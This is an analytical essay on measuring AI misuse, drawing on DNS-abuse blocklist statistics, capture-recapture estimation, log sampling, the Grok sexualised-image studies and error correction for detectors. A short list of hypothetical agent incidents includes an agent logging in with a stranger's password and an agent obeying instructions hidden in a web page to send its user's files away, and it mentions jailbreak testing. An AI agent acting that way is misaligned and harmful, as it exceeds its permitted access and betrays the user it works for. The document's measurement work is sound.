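ICANN requires a registrar to act when the information readily available to it supports a reasonable determination that someone is using the domain name for abuse. That information can include the account's age and the customer's other activity. An AI provider could apply the same test and count a dual-use request as misuse only when something beyond the text of the request points to a harmful purpose, such as a list of stolen email addresses in the same conversation or a report from the bank whose name the user copied.

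Providers should report the remaining doubtful cases separately as "undetermined". A provider that drops them can lower its reported misuse rate by investigating less. Counting them all as misuse would inflate the rate of a provider with many security professionals among its customers. The undetermined category may be large, because NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played in about half of its corrected total for 2025, and the untagged names in Interisle's count pose a similar problem.

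For a few requests, the user's purpose matters much less. Producing sexual images of children is harmful whatever the user's motive, so a provider can count such a case as misuse based on the content alone.

Researchers who test safeguards phrase requests to get past a model's restrictions, which is known as jailbreaking. A successful test shows that the model can be made to give a harmful answer, but the researcher was not planning any harm. If tests counted as misuse, the most closely studied provider would have the worst record. However, a provider can't believe everyone who claims to be a researcher.

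One workable rule is to exclude a test from the misuse count only if the researcher registered the account beforehand or reported the result to the provider within a fixed time, such as thirty days. The provider would publish the number of excluded cases so that readers could see any sudden rise in attempts claimed as research.

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, for example by running programs and using websites. They can do things their users never requested, and only some of these acts count as misuse.

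- A user tells an agent to get a competitor's private customer list, and the agent guesses a password. The user wanted a harmful result, so this is misuse even though the user never mentioned breaking in.
- A user asks for a cheap hotel, and the agent logs in with a stranger's password that it found on a web page. No person set out to do harm. The provider should record this as an agent incident, because it reveals something about the model and nothing about the customer.
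- A stranger hides instructions in a web page, and the agent reads them and sends its user's files to the stranger. The stranger has misused the system through an innocent person's account, much as a hacker uses a compromised domain.
- A user switches off all confirmation steps, tells the agent to succeed at any cost, and it breaks into a system. Unless other evidence shows what the user expected, this belongs among the undetermined cases.

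Published figures need to include agent incidents somewhere, because otherwise a provider could leave out an embarrassing case by deciding that the model was at fault.

Existing classifications do not draw these lines. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents from a public database into nine domains and classed 81 of them (61%) as misuse. The misuse domain includes deepfakes and disinformation, but also hidden instructions to models and "shadow AI", meaning staff who use tools their employer has not approved. An employee who secretly summarises a memo with a chatbot may break a company rule without preparing any harm. The fact that every incident fitted one of the nine domains is weak evidence for the scheme, because almost anything would fit domains this broad. A better test would be whether two people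 sorting the incidents separately put them in the same domains.

### Five acts under three companies' rules

One possible definition of misuse is a policy violation, since every large AI provider publishes rules for its users. The table compares five acts under Anthropic's Usage Policy of September 2025, OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024, and each company's general terms.

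| Act | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a phishing email | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Writing a sexually explicit story about fictional adults | Banned | No general ban | Banned, with possible exceptions for artistic work |
| Writing a leaflet for an election candidate | Allowed unless it is deceptive or targets profiled voters | Banned as political campaigning | Allowed unless it is misleading |
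| Testing the model's safeguards without permission | Banned | Banned | Banned, with possible exceptions for scientific work |
| Training a rival model on the answers | Banned in the usage policy | Banned in the terms of use | Banned in the terms of service |

Suppose the same five users went to each company and each committed one of these acts. Leaving possible exceptions aside, Anthropic would record four violations of its usage policy, and OpenAI and Google three each. OpenAI's three would include the election leaflet, and Google's the explicit story. If the companies also counted breaches of their general terms, OpenAI and Google would each record four. The phishing email is the only act that plainly breaks all three companies' rules and harms a member of the public.

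All three companies also keep revising their rules, so some entries in the table may already be out of date. Before September 2025, Anthropic banned campaign material much more broadly, so an honest leaflet that broke its rules that summer would have been allowed by the autumn. A fall in violations after such a change would not mean that users behaved better.

When AI providers count violations of their own rules, a provider that bans more acts will find more violations among the same users, and could lower its total by deleting a rule. Domain registrars can't do this with ICANN's five categories of DNS abuse, which is the main advantage of a shared definition.

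### Distillation

The last row of the table concerns distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Suppose a company opens thousands of accounts with a rival, asks millions of questions about mathematics and programming, and trains its own model on the replies. Each exchange looks like ordinary use, and none of the answers would harm a reader. But the company has broken the rival's terms, and the rival has lost part of the advantage it paid to develop.

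There is a case for calling distillation misuse. The company doing it may have used false identities or stolen payment cards to open the accounts. The new model may also lack the original's safeguards, so that people can use it for things the first provider would have refused. A provider that expects this has reason to treat distillation as a safety problem.

But the public harm depends on what the second company does next. If it added good safeguards and sold a cheaper model, most users would be better off. The provider loses out immediately, and it also does the counting, so it has a motive to present a commercial dispute as a danger to the public. One campaign run through 5,000 accounts could add more to the total than all the fraudsters the provider caught that month, and a reader who saw only the total would think crime had surged.

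Huwyler lists "model extraction/theft" under threats to intellectual property and "oracle/extraction attacks" under adversarial threats. Neither is in the misuse domain, but the overlap shows how easily two reviewers could classify the same case differently. Trademark infringement raises a similar problem in the debate over DNS abuse. Bayer and colleagues include it in their definition, while ICANN's five categories leave it out, even though a fake shop may harm customers as well as the brand.

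Providers should therefore leave distillation out of a shared misuse rate and report it on a separate line for harm to the provider. That line should also include customers who share accounts against the rules or use the service harmlessly from an unsupported country. If a distiller pays with stolen cards, the provider can still count that as fraud, because the cardholders are victims.

### A shared core

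Providers do not need to agree on everything they prohibit in order to publish comparable figures. They need a short list of acts that harm someone other than the provider and that all of them already ban, either by name or as illegal activity. Five categories would be enough to start with:

| Category | An answer counts when the model | Can a reviewer usually decide from the text or image alone? |
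|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | Produces abuse material or helps someone groom a child | Yes |
| Fraud and impersonation | Helps someone obtain money, passwords or personal data by deception | No |
| Break-ins and malware | Helps someone enter, damage or spy on a computer system without permission | No |
| Sexual images without consent | Produces a sexual image of a real adult who has not agreed to it | Sometimes |
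| Weapons of mass casualty | Gives practical help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon | Often |

The last column matters for interpreting the results. Two honest reviewers will probably agree on most cases of child abuse material but disagree on many cases of fraud, so a small difference between two providers' fraud rates means little.

Each category needs separate rates for attempts and answers. If fraud is the most common category, a combined rate would mostly measure fraud. A provider that stopped 500 crude scam emails could then appear to have improved even though it helped one more person with a nerve agent. Some cases belong to two categories, such as a phishing email with malware attached. When a domain name is listed for more than one type of abuse, Interisle counts it once under each type and once in the total number of names, and AI providers could do the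 same.

Reviewers can sort the cases that fit none of the five categories by asking four questions in order:

1. Did the act harm or threaten anyone other than the provider? If not, it goes on the line for harm to the provider.
2. Did a person seek the harm? If the agent acted without any such request, it is an agent incident.
3. Is the purpose clear enough for a reasonable determination? If not, the case is undetermined.
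4. Does a core category describe it? If not, the reviewer records it as "other harm" and writes a short description.

A case that fits the core must also pass the second and third questions to count there. Providers would publish the size of every line alongside the core rates, because a company could otherwise move awkward cases into an unpublished line.

The "other" line needs a rule for turning common types of act into named categories, or it will grow until it holds more than the named categories do, as the blocklists' untagged names have done. Once a year, the providers and whoever collects their figures could review the descriptions. Any type of act that two or more providers had reported, and that made up at least a tenth of the line, would become a named category from the following January. Where records allowed, the providers would recount the previous year under the new categories,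 so that the change did not look like a rise in misuse. Under this rule, investment scams of the kind FUNNULL supported could have had their own published rate without any change to registrars' contractual duties.

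## Finding misuse and estimating what was missed

A shared definition determines which cases belong in a count, but someone still has to find them. A source's coverage is the share of all real cases that it finds. If one source finds 50% of phishing domains and another finds 5%, their counts will differ tenfold for the same month and registrars.

### Two lists make up most of the total

Interisle has published the number of domain names that each of its blocklists added in 2025. The counts include names of any age, so the totals exceed the 8.5 million listed names that were new that year.

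| List | What it covers | Names listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | Phishing, malware, botnets, other risky names | 9,773,569 |
| SURBL | Phishing, malware, other risky names | 6,536,604 |
| APWG | Phishing | 207,812 |
| Invaluement | Risky names found in spam | 183,107 |
| PhishTank | Phishing | 100,097 |
| OpenPhish | Phishing | 95,412 |
| Malware Patrol | Malware, botnets | 17,042 |
| URLhaus | Malware | 11,503 |

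Interisle uses all eight lists, which together contain 14,855,456 different domain names. ICANN's Domain Metrica uses six sources but skips untagged names, so Interisle can only say that its total is below 9,831,489. The NetBeacon Institute's four sources listed 375,311 names.

Nearly all of the fortyfold gap between Interisle's and NetBeacon's counts comes from Spamhaus and SURBL, which NetBeacon does not use. The other six lists together contain at most about 615,000 distinct names, which would be the total if no name appeared more than once.

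Low coverage can distort a ranking because projects miss a larger share of cases in some places than in others. In November 2025, Interisle counted nearly eleven times as many phishing domains as NetBeacon overall. Under .icu, it counted 8,683, almost sixteen times the 554 phishing and malware domains combined that NetBeacon found. As a result, .icu looks better against its competitors in NetBeacon's data than in Interisle's.

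Domain endings can rank very differently for abuse depending on which blocklists are used. In *How Choice of Reputation Blocklists Affects DNS Abuse Metrics*, Hernandez Ganan (2025) used ICANN's own data to rank unnamed endings by their abuse rates from January to May 2025. One ending ranked 8th on all the lists combined but 51st on only the open lists, which volunteers and public projects maintain. Only five of the top ten stayed in the top ten. Hernandez Ganan explains that open lists depend on what people report, while commercial list makers see more through their own customers and equipment but also miss some abuse.

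Hernandez Ganan recommends combining open and commercial lists. But the combined ranking was identical to the commercial one in all ten places, because the commercial lists are much larger. Adding a small list to a large one barely changes the result, even if the small list covers something the large one misses. Publishing the ranking under each set of lists separately would be more informative. The two domain endings that ranked first and second under every set clearly have a problem, but the evidence is much weaker for the one that moved from 8th to 51st.

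### What the lists miss

Researchers can measure coverage by checking whether the lists include bad domains that someone found by other means. In May 2025, the FBI published more than 332,000 domains that it had traced to FUNNULL, which supplied infrastructure to scam gangs. Interisle found only 56.6% of them on its lists. Some list makers may have added domains because the FBI had published them, so the lists' coverage without the FBI's help was probably lower. But FUNNULL spread related domains over many registrars and domain endings to avoid detection, and less careful criminals may be easier to find.

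FUNNULL registered .pink domain names that were five-digit numbers in sequence, with gaps. In Interisle's sample of fourteen of these names, from 22238.pink to 22322.pink, Spamhaus had listed four and SURBL a different one. The FBI had identified two others, and no source had found the remaining seven. Coverage was worse for a set of 442 .pink names that began with "teleg" and imitated the messaging service Telegram. Only 77 of them were on the blocklists.

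Blocklists also miss domains that exist very briefly. *DarkDNS* (2024) identified 42,358 names that were deleted so soon after registration that they never appeared in the regular snapshots of the directory. Two large registrars told the researchers that such names were most likely malicious. Blocklists flagged only 5% of them, and 94% of those were flagged after they had been deleted. This gap hides how many names criminals buy, but it may not make a ranking of registrars less fair, since a name that a registrar removes within hours has had little time to harm anyone.

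Blocklist coverage also depends on where criminals host their phishing pages. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) tested Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in Chrome. The list covered 74.2% of phishing pages on sites that criminals ran themselves, but only 18.4% of those on free web hosting services.

### From 8.5 million domains to 16.8 million

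Interisle tried to estimate how many malicious names its sources had missed. It raised its count from 8.5 million to 10.1 million and then to 16.8 million, which is 20% of the generic names registered in 2025.

The starting figure is close to a plain count. Interisle added some names that were not on any list, taken from the files of police, courts and security firms, and a few of the listed names are compromised domains. Neither is likely to change the figure much.

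The first addition covers names registered in 2025 that list makers will not flag until later in 2026. Some criminals leave a domain unused for months because filters trust older names more. Interisle assumed that late listings would add 2% of the year's registrations, or about 1.7 million names. As evidence, it used the 2.32 million names registered in 2024 that list makers added between June and December 2025. Using that number unchanged would have given a total of 10.8 million, so the assumption is cautious.

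The months Interisle relied on may have been unusual, because they followed the FBI's release. But even if list makers had added all the matching FUNNULL names in that period, those names would explain only about 188,000 of the 2.32 million. One possible reason to expect more late listings is that the registrar GMO sold over a million .bond names in November and December 2025, at about 75 US cents each, and list makers began to flag them in large numbers only in late March. A more serious doubt is whether the late additions are malicious registrations, since a domain flagged after a year has had more time to be hacked. Anyone can check the 10.1 million figure by repeating Interisle's count in January 2027.

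The second addition is much larger and rests on weaker evidence. It comes from *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, in which Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues at ICANN studied 16.6 million names from the first three months of 2025. They grouped names that had the same registrar and nameservers (the machines that give out a domain's address) and were registered within seconds of each other. They kept only batches of 10 to 1,000 names with similar spelling. If a list had flagged one name in a batch for phishing, malware or botnets, they treated the rest as suspect. This gave about 266,000 suspect names that were on no list, which they summarised as two more names for every three listed. Interisle applied that ratio to 10.1 million.

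This multiplication has several problems.

- Cheadle and colleagues left spam out when they calculated the ratio, but most of Interisle's names come from lists that include spam and other untagged names. ICANN's sample contained about 1.5 million listed names once spam was included, and 266,000 is only 18% of that. That percentage is too low for Interisle's purpose, because the researchers did not look for neighbours of names listed only as spam, but it shows how much the choice of base matters.
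- They followed the lists only until the end of May 2025, so a name listed in June counted as missed. Interisle had already added late listings in its previous step, and therefore counts some names twice.
- Their summary is inconsistent. They call the increase 80%, which would be four extra names for every five listed.
- One registrar checked a sample of the batches against its customer records. It confirmed that larger batches usually belonged to a single account, but this does not prove that the customer was a criminal. Advertising networks and companies protecting their brands also buy names in batches.

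The result also depends heavily on how one defines a batch. An earlier version of the study, presented at the network operators' meeting RIPE 90, found 179,344 extra names, or 104% of the listed names in batches. The published figures come to about 260%, apparently on the same basis. Mashood and Nabeel used a looser definition, under which any five malicious names with the same registrar and registration date form a batch, and 77.9% of their names qualified. Nobody could safely extend that definition to unlisted names, because GoDaddy alone sold about 34,000 names a day in 2025, mostly to unrelated customers.

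Interisle ran its own search for associated names under .loan, .pink and .gift, starting from the same broad lists as its main count and then checking every record by hand. Its ratios therefore suit the projection better than ICANN's, and they are also lower. The table applies each ratio to the 10.1 million.

| Source of the ratio | Extra names per 100 listed | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheadle and colleagues, "80%" | 80 | 18.2 million |
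| Cheadle and colleagues, two for every three | 67 | 16.8 million |
| Interisle, .gift | 63 | 16.5 million |
| Interisle, .loan | 41 | 14.2 million |
| Interisle, .pink | 38 | 13.9 million |
| ICANN's extra names against all listed names, with spam | 18 | 11.9 million |

The estimate of about 14 million, or 16% to 17% of new names, is therefore better supported than 16.8 million. It is still uncertain, because Interisle picked .loan and .pink for their suspicious growth, and .gift had only 528 listed names to start from. The true number could also be higher than any of these totals, because Cheadle and colleagues ignored batches of more than 1,000 names, and neither they nor Interisle could reliably connect names that one gang had bought from different registrars over several weeks.

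Interisle adds that the security firm Infoblox classed 25% of the new domains it saw in 2025 as malicious or suspicious, but this is weak support because "suspicious" may include many harmless names. Whatever the right total is, multiplying every registrar's count by the same number would not change their ranking. Correcting the ranking would require a separate estimate of coverage for each registrar.

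### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists have a method for counting animals they cannot see. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later catch some more. If 30% of the second catch carries a mark, then the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish in the lake. The method is called capture-recapture, and two blocklists can take the place of the two catches:

Estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both

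Suppose list A has 600 bad names, list B has 400, and 120 names are on both. List A contains 30% of the names on list B, so if B is a fair sample, A also contains about 30% of all bad names. The estimated total is 600 × 400 ÷ 120, or 2,000. Together, the two lists contain 880 different names, so about 1,120 are on neither.

Interisle does not publish the overlap between Spamhaus and SURBL, but its totals show that between about 1.45 million and 2.07 million names are on both. The eight lists have 16,925,146 entries but only 14,855,456 different names, so about 2.07 million entries are repeats, and the overlap cannot be larger than that. Spamhaus and SURBL alone have 16,310,173 entries, about 1.45 million more than the number of different names, so at least that many names are on both.

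If the two lists share 2.07 million domains, the formula gives a total of about 31 million bad domains for 2025, and if they share 1.45 million, it gives about 44 million. Interisle's eight lists would then have found between a third and a half of the total. These figures are the writer's own estimates, not measurements. The range reflects only the uncertainty about the overlap, and the method also relies on assumptions that the two lists do not meet.

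Both lists must cover the same kinds of abuse. If SURBL lists a kind of fake shop that Spamhaus ignores, those names can never be on both lists, and the missing overlap can make the formula greatly overestimate how many names both lists missed. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared free blocklists with real internet traffic and found no overlap between the names that matched a phishing and scam list and those that matched a malware list, so applying the formula would mean dividing by zero.

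The lists must also find names independently of each other. Spamhaus and SURBL both search the text of spam messages, and Spamhaus now includes data from URLhaus. Shared sources make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) recounts the same problem in estimating the size of the web from the overlap between search engines. Lawrence and Giles, who made that estimate in 1998, called it a lower bound for this reason.

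Finally, the formula works only if every name is about equally easy to find. Suppose there are 1,000 phishing pages on criminals' own sites and 1,000 on free hosts, and two unrelated lists each cover 74% of the first group and 18% of the second, as Google's list roughly did. Each list finds 920 pages, and they share 580. The formula gives about 1,460 pages instead of 2,000, because both lists tend to find the easy pages and miss the hard ones. Dobra and Fienberg later allowed for such differences among pages in the search engine case, and their estimate was about 2.5 times the original.

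Differences in scope between the lists push the estimate up, while shared sources and hard-to-find names push it down. Nobody can say which effect is larger without the lists. Weaver and Collins applied the method to two large collections of phishing reports in *Fishing for phishes* (2007). Criminals can vary a web address endlessly, and the researchers reduced this problem by grouping similar attempts into scams and counting blocks of internet addresses. Anyone applying the method to AI misuse would similarly have to choose whether to count conversations, accounts or campaigns.

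### Sampling an AI provider's logs

Outsiders have no lists of misused AI conversations to compare, but an AI provider can draw conversations at random from its logs and have reviewers read what the user asked and what the model answered. Random sampling works less well for domains, because a researcher will often find an empty page where the criminal has not used the name yet or has already abandoned it.

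The provider needs to sample both the conversations its detector flagged and those it did not. Suppose a company handles ten million conversations in a month and its classifier flags 20,000. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 45 cases of misuse, which suggests 900 among all 20,000. They also read 50,000 of the unflagged conversations and find one case. Each conversation in that second sample represents about 200 unflagged ones, so the best estimate is that the classifier missed 200 cases and its coverage is 82%.

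However, an estimate based on one case is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases runs from about 5 to 1,100, so the classifier's coverage could be anywhere from 45% to 99%. Even if the reviewers had found no cases, the classifier could still have missed about 600. To estimate the number of missed cases to within roughly 20%, the reviewers would have to find about a hundred of them, which at this rate would mean reading five million conversations.

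A provider can reduce the review work by sampling more heavily where it expects missed cases, such as among new accounts or in languages its classifier handles badly, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It can also have an AI model review the sample first and pass doubtful cases to people, but it must then estimate what the model missed. For rare misuse, such as help with making a nerve agent, any sample small enough to review will be too small to produce a useful rate.

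The sample leaves out unrecorded conversations and any use of downloaded weights. A provider should therefore state what share of its traffic it sampled from, because it could otherwise report a precise rate that covers only a small part of its business.

Random reading also requires employees to look at strangers' private conversations. To reduce this intrusion, Anthropic built Clio, a system it described in 2024. A model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. A model then describes each group, under instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that are too small, and analysts see the descriptions instead of the conversations.

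This kind of analysis can reveal misuse that nobody thought to look for, such as hundreds of accounts asking for nearly the same advertisement. It is much less suited to measuring a misuse rate, because discarding small groups to protect privacy also removes lone offenders, and a single group may include both honest and dishonest users. In the credit union case, for example, the fraudster and the credit union's own staff would both appear under something like "writing notices to bank customers". Providers could use Clio to decide where to sample, then have reviewers read a limited number of conversations there.

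### Two detectors on the same logs

Capture-recapture could work better inside an AI provider than it does for blocklists, because the provider can control the conditions. Both detectors must cover the same conversations over the same period, and neither may receive information from the other. Reviewers must apply one definition to everything that either detector flags, because the two seldom make the same mistakes and wrong flags would therefore inflate the estimated total. Each case needs an identifier so that the provider can tell which ones both detectors found.

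Two classifiers trained on the same examples would not be independent in practice. Both would catch a crude request for a phishing page and miss a polite request for a system upgrade notice that could be used for phishing. Their detections would overlap heavily, which would make the provider's coverage look excellent.

A better pair of channels would be outside reports of harm, such as complaints from banks or requests from the police, and a classifier that reads text. Suppose the classifier finds 600 confirmed fraud cases in a month, and outside reports lead investigators to 50 cases, 30 of which the classifier had also found. The classifier's coverage is then about 60%, and the estimated total is 1,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 830 to 1,300. Since the police and banks mostly notice frauds that succeed, this estimate is of little use for counting attempts that the model refused. With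 a third channel, the provider could test whether two of them tend to find the same cases.

The method cannot compare two companies if each runs its own detector on its own logs, because no conversation would be in both sets of logs. An auditor with access to both companies' logs could run one detector on all of them, but would still have to estimate the share of misuse it catches at each company. That share could differ, just as the coverage of Interisle's lists differs between domain endings.

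### Measuring Grok from outside

Outsiders can measure misuse directly when an AI system publishes its answers. Users of the social network X can publicly ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter a photograph, and Grok's account posts the result. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *The New York Times*, 2026) reports that the group drew a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images (65%), of which 101 probably showed children.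 CCDH scaled these counts up to a total of 4.6 million images, which gave estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 that probably showed children.

The arithmetic is correct, and with a sample this large, sampling error would move the first figure by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, with a sampling range of about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH's total is also consistent with the newspaper's separate figure of more than 4.4 million images over nine of the same eleven days.

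The larger uncertainty is about what CCDH counted. It classed an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The definition does not require the person to be real or to have refused consent. If someone asked Grok to edit a photograph of themselves so that they appeared in a swimsuit, the result would count, so the three million is an estimate of sexualised images and not of misuse.

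Other researchers measured the same account with different definitions and dates.

| Who measured | Sample | What they counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 25 December–1 January | 53% |
| CCDH | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 29 December–8 January | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | 1–7 January | 41% |
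| AI Forensics | Not stated | People in minimal attire | 13–14 January | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with images | Sexual images of real people that a user had explicitly requested | 19 February–27 March | About 3% |

The newspaper counted only women, which explains part of the gap between 41% and 65%. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first survey by the research group AI Forensics, found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same held for CCDH's sample, leaving out men would reduce 65% to about 53%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the newspaper's stricter classification, since it describes its estimate as conservative.

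Only the two AI Forensics figures can be used to judge change over time, because they use the same definition. The second, from *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), came after X had limited the feature to paying users. The drop from 53% to below 10% is strong evidence that the restrictions had an effect on X. Comparing CCDH's 65% with the 3% from spring would exaggerate the change, because the later study counted something much narrower.

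*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) comes closest to measuring misuse. The researchers collected two million public conversations with Grok and kept those in which it had made an image. An AI model compared each request with the images before and after, and flagged 2,643 conversations. One of the researchers checked all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations kept. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users wrote as if they were the person in the picture. Excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

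Fontana and colleagues think they missed few cases, because the model found about 98% of the true cases in a test on 200 conversations. But they chose 100 conversations that the model had flagged and 100 that it had not, although unflagged conversations outnumbered flagged ones by 18 to 1 in the full data. One missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations would produce a result of about 98%. If 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were missed cases, that would add about 470 cases and raise the rate from 3% to 4%. The test was too small to rule out a much higher number of missed cases, or one close to zero. Reading a few thousand unflagged conversations would have given a better estimate of that number than checking more of the flagged ones.

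Missing images add to the uncertainty. The model could not retrieve the pictures for 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them, and abusive images are more likely than others to disappear. If all of these conversations were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%. The collection method may also have distorted the sample. The researchers visited Grok's page at random times and took the latest twenty or so conversations, so a conversation at a quiet hour was more likely to be selected than one at a busy hour.

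A few users can also change the measured rate. Nine accounts produced 20% of the confirmed cases, so banning them would have cut the rate to about 2.4% if nobody had taken their place.

All these figures concern what Grok posted publicly on X. Conger and colleagues report that the January restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private, and AI Forensics obtained far more explicit images there than on X. If users moved to the app after January, a fall measured on X would overstate the real decline. Researchers cannot always access the public posts either. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and Fontana and colleagues collected their data through ten accounts created for the purpose.

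## Detection errors and changes in the detector

An AI model flagged 2,643 Grok conversations for Fontana and colleagues, and a human reviewer rejected 1,117 of them. Most published counts of misuse include such false positives because nobody has checked the flags by hand. For rare kinds of misuse, false positives can raise the measured rate more than missed cases lower it. A change in the detector can also change the rate even if users' behavior stays the same.

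### Blocking a name and judging a company

A wrong entry on a blocklist does limited damage, so list makers accept some false positives rather than miss a dangerous domain. If a list wrongly includes a florist's new domain, some of the florist's emails go to spam until the list maker removes the entry.

Errors have different consequences when a regulator or journalist uses the same list to judge a registrar. The florist's domain counts against the company that sold it, and may stay in a published total after the list maker has removed the entry. The registrar can't prevent such errors, because it did nothing wrong when it sold the name. The errors also add up, since harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones.

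When abuse is rare, even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false reports. In Amazon's scan of its training data for abuse images, 99.6% of reports were false. If the "billions" of items scanned were two billion, the scan wrongly flagged about one in 1,800 harmless items, but confirmed abuse images made up about two items in a million.

False positives can distort a ranking of companies because companies with different customers will have different rates of them. Security professionals, for example, will set off more false alarms than most customers.

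### Correcting the flagged share

Medical tests have the same problem, since they miss some sick people and wrongly diagnose some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain step by step. It requires two facts about the detector:

- Sensitivity is the share of misused conversations that the detector flags, which is the same as its coverage.
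- Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that the detector leaves unflagged.

The flagged conversations are a mixture of misuse that the detector caught and harmless conversations that it flagged by mistake:

Flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

True rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

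Suppose an AI provider handles ten million conversations in a month and its detector flags 30,000 of them, or 0.30%. If sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 99.8%, the true misuse rate is (0.003 − 0.002) ÷ (0.8 − 0.002), or about 0.13%. The detector caught about 10,000 misused conversations, missed 2,500 and wrongly flagged 20,000 harmless ones. If specificity is 99.9% instead, the true misuse rate is about 0.25%, twice as high.

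The table gives the true rate for other values, always with 0.30% of conversations flagged.

| Specificity | 60% sensitivity | 80% sensitivity | 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.8% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| 99.9% | 0.33% | 0.25% | 0.21% |
| 100% | 0.50% | 0.38% | 0.32% |

A change of 0.1 percentage points in specificity affects the estimated misuse rate more here than a change of 35 points in sensitivity. At a specificity of 99.7%, false positives alone would account for every flag. Below 99.7%, the formula gives a negative misuse rate, which means the estimate of the detector's specificity is wrong.

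Small errors matter this much because misuse is rare. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, applied the same correction where flaws were common. Its detector had a specificity of only 94.2%, far worse than the invented provider's, but the correction moved the share of flawed add-ons only from 26.1% to 26.5%. There were so many flawed add-ons that the misses nearly cancelled out the false positives.

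Pinterest estimates what share of the views on its platform go to content that breaks its rules by having an AI model label a random sample. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are mistakes. Pinterest publishes the uncorrected figure internally while the false positive rate is below about a tenth of the measured rate, and corrects it otherwise. By that rule, the invented provider would have to correct its 0.30% unless its specificity was above 99.97%.

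Dobi and colleagues add that most of Pinterest's false positives are borderline material that falls just inside the rules, and few are clearly innocent pictures. AI providers may find the same, which is another reason to report undetermined cases separately.

The correction does not help when a detector finds almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked the work of agents handling transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known error patterns, and in one set of conversations it flagged no errors. If a judge flags nothing and never raises false alarms, the formula gives a true rate of zero, whatever the judge's sensitivity. An AI provider that reports no misuse should therefore have to show that its detector can detect misuse.

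### How much to check by hand

A provider estimates its detector's sensitivity and specificity from conversations that people have labelled, so the size of these samples limits how precise the corrected rate can be. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the number of conversations the detector scanned and the numbers of harmless and harmful ones that people labelled. With ten million scanned conversations, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled samples.

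When misuse is rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the harmless conversations. The table applies the method to the invented provider, assuming an estimated specificity of 99.8% from the labelled sample.

| Harmless conversations labelled | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 to 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% to 0.24% |
| 100,000 | 0.09% to 0.16% |

By comparison, 100 labelled cases of misuse are enough to reduce the uncertainty from sensitivity to about 0.01 percentage points either way.

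An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how unreliable a corrected rate can be when the harmless sample is too small. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced this to 2.4%, but the estimate of specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected figure would have been about 5.7% if that person had tested negative, and below zero if one more had tested positive.

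A 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that the survey's revised estimate of the share of residents with antibodies was 1.2% before weighting for demographics and 2.8% after. One reanalysis gave a range of 0% to 2.1%. The test's specificity was probably between 98.8% and 99.8%, a range too wide to give a precise estimate for an infection that few people had yet caught.

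A provider can avoid most of the labelling by reading the flagged conversations instead. In a random 1,000 of the 30,000, reviewers would find about 334 real cases, which suggests that about 10,000 of the flags are correct. Dividing by a sensitivity of 80% gives about 12,500 cases, or a true rate of 0.125%, with an interval of about 0.11% to 0.14%. This is more precise than the result from labelling 100,000 harmless conversations. However, the provider has to repeat this every month, because the share of correct flags falls when misuse becomes rarer, even if the detector has not changed.

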